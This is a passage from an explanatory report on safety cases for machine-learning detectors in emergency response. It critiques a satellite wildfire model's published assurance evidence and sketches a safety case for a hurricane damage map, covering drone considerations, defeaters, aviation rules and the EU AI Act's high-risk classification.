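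A failure in a later stage sends the developers back to an earlier one, for example to collect more images of fires in fog.

The last stage matters because some dangers appear only in use. When doctors began using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer, they found that it recognised the cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue, a hazard its designers had not listed. A damage map could fail in a similar way if it gave a house the right damage grade but the wrong address.

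Hawkins considers the requirements and the data the hardest parts. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with requirements using a car that has to recognise stop signs. Its detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace all three limits with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector could reach that score and still miss too many signs, so, as they acknowledge, the developers would have to show that 0.90 guarantees the original limits.

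Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment and to a car's emergency braking. These examples show that developers can follow the method, but testing whether it leads to fewer accidents would require comparing models developed with it to similar models developed without it.

### The satellite wildfire case

Hawkins and colleagues applied all six stages to a model for eight small satellites that would look for wildfires over Oregon. The model runs on the satellite, as some models run on drones, because alerts are faster to send than images. Over a 10-megabit link, 30 text alerts take 0.12 seconds to send, while 30 full images take about eight minutes.

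The case starts from two hazards: emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that does not exist.

| Hazard | Requirement for the whole system | Requirement for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Locate a fire within 200 metres | Mark nothing 6 or more pixels outside the real fire |
| Missed fire | Inform emergency services within 3 hours of the start | None, because this depends mainly on orbits and communications |
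| Missed fire | Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite photographs | Detect 95% of real fires above a set intensity |
| False alarm | Raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month | Raise no more than 52 a month |

The model also has to meet its limits across several land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons. The scope excludes night, desert, sea and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres.

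The model had not yet flown, so all the evidence came from stored images. The developers trained it mainly on South American images from 2018 and tested it on 1,000 small tiles from the same collection. It missed eight fires and raised no false alarms.

A team from another organisation then collected harder images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, New England and the Canadian prairies. The developers did not know which images contained fires. The model failed on every Tokyo image because it reported many fires that were not there. It failed on only one other image, where it put the fire in the wrong place.

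Researchers simulated satellite passes over Oregon, using real images and hardware set up to resemble the satellite's. The model made 921 detections. The researchers had no reliable record of which fires were burning when each image was taken, so they judged the detections by eye. They counted the errors under three rules that differed in how strictly they treated doubtful pixels.

| Counting rule | Missed fires | False alarms |
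|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model meets its limit for missed fires and "marginally" exceeds its limit for false alarms, but only under the strictest rule. The second conclusion is too favourable. The 96 false alarms under that rule are 85% above the limit of 52. More importantly, the limit is for a month, whereas the paper describes the 921 detections as coming from a satellite pass. Two such passes in a month would produce 54 false alarms under the moderate rule, which is also over the limit.

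The limit is also generous. The figure of 52 is an average for the whole United States, but the requirement applies it to Oregon, which has about 3% of the country's area. Oregon's share by area would be one or two false alarms a month.

The results on the 1,000 tiles have similar weaknesses. A tile counted as a false alarm only if the overlap score for its non-fire pixels fell below 0.99. Each tile has 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels, so the model could mark 23 pixels of an empty tile as fire, about two hectares at 30 metres per pixel, without the tile counting as an error. The paper also reports that the model found 99.2% of fires, but this figure comes from dividing the eight misses by all 1,000 tiles, which is correct only if every tile contained a fire. If fewer than 160 did, the model missed more than 5% of fires and failed its requirement.

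The independent images were too few to confirm a 95% detection rate. Five land types, three levels of cloud and three options for the fire (small, large or none) make 45 combinations, 30 of them with a fire. Detecting the fire in one image of each of those 30 would still be compatible with missing up to 9.5% of fires. But the images were meant to expose weaknesses, and they did so very well in Tokyo.

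A known fault in the training labels may explain the Tokyo result. The automatic rules that produced the labels could mistake hot urban surfaces for fire, and the developers had accepted this as a normal limitation of a large dataset. After the test, the researchers recommended recording cities as places where the model should not be used. That is the right response, but the original scope included urban land, so the top claim must also be narrower.

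### What would change for a drone

A drone's height, angle and speed can all change within one flight, whereas a satellite in a fixed orbit photographs the ground from nearly the same height and angle every time. A drone's safety case would therefore need a permitted range for each of the three, and test images from across those ranges. Resolution was a problem even for the satellite. Its planned camera would take frames 2,100 pixels wide covering 32.5 kilometres, or about 15 metres per pixel, but the training images had 30-metre pixels. The same fire would span about twice as many pixels across as it did in training.

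Small errors in the camera angle would also matter more. If a drone 100 metres up sees a fire at 60 degrees from the vertical, the fire is 173 metres away along the ground. If the true angle is 61 degrees, the distance is 180 metres. An error of seven metres is harmless in an alert to a fire station, but it would probably make a drone dropping water miss a small fire.

The scope would also have to change, because fire services want drones to work at night and to find fires much smaller than 30 by 30 metres, both of which the satellite case excludes. At that size, the model also has to tell a wildfire from a campfire. For a drone that flies only on some days, a limit on false alarms per flight hour, based on how many alerts the crew can check, would be better than a monthly limit.

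A drone adds its own hazards because it can hit a helicopter or fall on someone. If it is allowed to drop its load without human approval, the safety case would need a separate, much stricter limit on false alarms.

It may be possible to prove some properties. Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022), in *veriFIRE*, describe an airborne wildfire detector with two neural networks. They are trying to verify that if the system classifies a fire correctly, it will still do so when the fire becomes more intense. Such a proof would not show that the detector recognises the original fire. Paterson and colleagues also warn that formal methods cannot yet handle many of the large networks used in industry.

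### A sketch for a building-damage map

Hawkins and colleagues leave maps of burnt areas and damaged property out of their safety case because they see the maps as commercial products with no direct effect on safety. That is reasonable when a company uses the maps to estimate its losses, but not when an emergency manager uses a damage map to decide where to send crews first.

A safety case for that use could begin with the claim that, in the first 72 hours after a hurricane in the south-eastern United States, managers can safely use the map, alongside emergency calls and other reports, to choose which streets crews visit first. The claim deliberately excludes aid payments, demolition decisions and treating a house as safe without a visit. The next table divides the claim into five parts and gives the evidence for CLARKE and the data behind it.

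| Sub-claim | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The maps and building outlines resemble those in the training data | Training maps ranged from 1.77 to 12.7 cm per pixel, which software can check | How fast the grades get worse as resolution falls or outlines shift |
| The labels match the real damage | Two rounds of review, but 29% disagreement between drone and satellite labels | A comparison with inspectors' grades |
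| The model finds most badly damaged buildings after a new hurricane | Macro F1 of 0.511 on four unseen disasters, for an earlier version | Recall for badly damaged buildings, for the current version |
| Checks catch the most harmful errors that remain | Researchers inspected every grade in 2024 and withheld one map's results | How many errors they found and how many they missed |
| Managers get the map in time and use it as intended | Training courses, and spreadsheets for those without mapping software | Whether the map changes decisions, and how to avoid the day's wait for images |

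This evidence would not support the top claim today. The third sub-claim is the weakest, because the only published test on unseen disasters with substantial damage gave a low score and used a different model. The second is the next weakest, because a better score would mean little if the labels were often wrong.

Inspections after one hurricane could help test a damage map made from drone imagery. If an agency required the map to identify at least 90% of badly damaged buildings, inspectors could visit a random sample of 100 such buildings and pass the map if it had missed no more than four. A map that found only 90% of them would pass 2.4% of the time, or 5.8% of the time if five misses were allowed. The sample would have to include badly damaged buildings that the map graded as intact, and the agency would have to repeat the check after other storms.

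Even a well-measured recall is not enough to estimate how many people would come to harm. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, describe the same gap in safety cases for automated cars. One template they discuss has a sample claim about the number of crashes per million miles and another about the share of images in which a detector recognises traffic lights, but nothing that connects the two. Their method identifies which sequences of errors would lead to a crash in which driving situations, then sets limits on those sequences.

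For a damage map, the connection could look like this. A hurricane badly damages 200 occupied houses, and the model grades 30% of them too low. Reviewers correct half of those errors, and phone calls or neighbours alert crews to 80% of the houses that remain. The number that crews reach late because of the map is

200 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 6.

If the phone network fails and other reports reveal only 20% of the houses, the number rises to

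200 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 24.

The model is equally accurate in both cases but causes four times as much harm in the second. These rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on one another, because both the model and the reviewers miss flooding inside a building with an intact roof. The calculation still shows what an agency would need to measure besides the model's score.

A safety case could more easily support the claim that crews reach no more houses late with the map than without it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, say such comparisons are common when there is no stable record of the truth, but warn that often nobody has certified the existing practice either. Managers who now wait a day for images may be making poor choices, in which case even a mediocre map would meet this standard. That might be a good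 reason to use the map, as long as nobody treats an improvement over current practice as proof that the map is accurate.

Lee and Zhu also warn that suppliers may make changes to a model that the user can't control. This would be a particular problem for a damage map built on a commercial vision-language model, because the agency might have tested a version that no longer exists.

### Convincing arguments that are wrong

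The main objection to safety cases is that they can persuade people without being sound. Developers, who want their system approved and know which evidence looks best, usually write the safety case themselves. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, warn that hidden assumptions can create false confidence and that reviewers are prone to confirmation bias. They report that such flaws contributed to several aviation incidents.

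The satellite safety case supports this objection. It is an orderly argument in a peer-reviewed journal, yet it compares a monthly limit with a count that seems to cover much less than a month. But writing the argument down was still valuable, because Hawkins and colleagues published their limits, thresholds and failures, which lets outsiders find the mistake. Outsiders could not check an agency's claim that its detector was "99.2% accurate" if the agency published nothing else.

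Supporters of safety cases respond to the objection by deliberately searching for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. Many begin with the word "unless". Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone whose battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. They sorted defeaters from 20 years of published work into seven broad categories. These include faulty logic, changes in operating conditions and weak evidence, such as unsuitable metrics or training data that omit local conditions.

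Applied to the damage map, the method produces objections such as these:

- The model does well on unseen disasters, unless the next one involves a type of building that was rare in all of them.
- Reviewers catch the serious errors, unless the damage is invisible from above.
- Crews use the map only to decide the order of visits, unless they run out of time and skip the streets marked "no damage".
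- The model withstands attacks after adversarial training, unless the attacker uses a method that the developers did not test.

The developers must then either find evidence against each defeater, change the system, or narrow the claim. For the third defeater, they could require crews to visit a random sample of houses marked "no damage" on the first day.

A checklist like this makes reviewers less likely to overlook an awkward subject, but they may still miss the failure that matters. The seven categories come from only six safety arguments in ten papers, some of them from the researchers' own drone work. Gohar and colleagues accept that relying on past cases may miss new kinds of risk. People who did not build the system and do not gain from its approval are likely to do a better job of searching for failures.

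### Aviation rules

The rules that aviation authorities are writing for machine learning are mainly about safe flight. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that aim to maintain aviation's current level of safety. Its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* also give the purpose as the safe use of AI in aviation.

EASA's proposal dates from November 2025 and is not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also updated its concept paper to include advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not be present. This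 change could eventually matter for drones that fly themselves.

Many emergency flights may fall outside EASA's rules, because the EU's basic aviation regulation excludes firefighting, police and search-and-rescue flights that a member state carries out in the public interest, unless the state chooses to apply it.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. It sets out a process for developing and approving safety-related aviation products that contain machine learning. Such products include a network that helps a drone avoid a helicopter, but not a program that grades roofs on a laptop after the drone has landed.

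European operators assess riskier drone flights using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It rates the danger to people on the ground and the chance of meeting another aircraft, then combines the two into a level that determines how much evidence the operator must provide. Neither rating accounts for mistakes in damage assessment, such as a vision model labelling a destroyed house "no damage".

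In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 covers drones under 55 pounds and limits, among other things, how high and how far from the pilot they can fly. A fire department can also fly under a separate FAA authorisation for public agencies. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would govern routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. These rules cover how drones are flown and don't require damage grades to be accurate, so a department could comply with all of them and still send crews to the wrong street because of an incorrect grade.

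The distinction is less clear when a model's output moves the drone. In the runway example from Asaadi and colleagues, the network's errors could steer the aircraft off the runway. Similarly, if a search drone descends whenever its detector is uncertain, a mistake about a person can bring it closer to trees or power lines. Its developers would need evidence about both the flight and the search.

Fire-service standards do not specify how accurate damage maps must be. NFPA 2400, the US National Fire Protection Association's standard for public-safety drones, covers how a department organises its drone operations, what its pilots must be able to do and how it maintains the aircraft, but it sets no minimum recall for finding people or destroyed houses. Emergency managers who use CLARKE depend largely on training from its developers, who know its faults best but also want agencies to use it.

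### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, either because they are safety components of certain regulated products or because Annex III lists their use. Point 5(d) of that annex covers systems intended to dispatch emergency first response services or prioritise their dispatch.

A damage map seems to fit this description if the supplier offers it for deciding which streets rescue crews visit first. It would probably fall outside the description if the supplier offered it only for estimating repair costs or planning inspectors' routes, because inspectors are not usually first responders. In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy explains that the classification depends on the intended purpose. However, a supplier cannot safely rely on a vague statement of purpose if its training course teaches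 managers to use the map to decide where to send crews.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Suppliers would therefore have a weak argument if they claimed that their system falls outside that class because the manager sets the priorities rather than taking them from the map.

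A better argument is that the map only prepares information for a later decision. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks if the system poses no significant risk and does not materially influence the outcome. A map that only sorts photographs by street might qualify, but one that ranks streets by damage probably would not, because its purpose is to influence the order of visits.

Using the grades to decide who gets aid could trigger a different part of the list, point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance. A map used to help decide which households receive such assistance after a flood could therefore be high-risk even if rescue crews never see it.

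The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on emergency calls and dispatch, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and has no formal timetable for adopting it.

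The duties themselves are also still to come. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including emergency dispatch.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

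The final compliance date for systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy. This date probably matters most for systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, such as a damage model that a regional fire service bought in 2026.

The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, allow for human oversight and declare how accurate their systems are, but it sets no minimum accuracy. A supplier could therefore report a score on held-out images from a flood already in its training data, unless regulators or the standards require more. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. An agency buying a damage model before the others are ready could set its own requirement in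 the contract, such as a test on disasters entirely absent from the training data.
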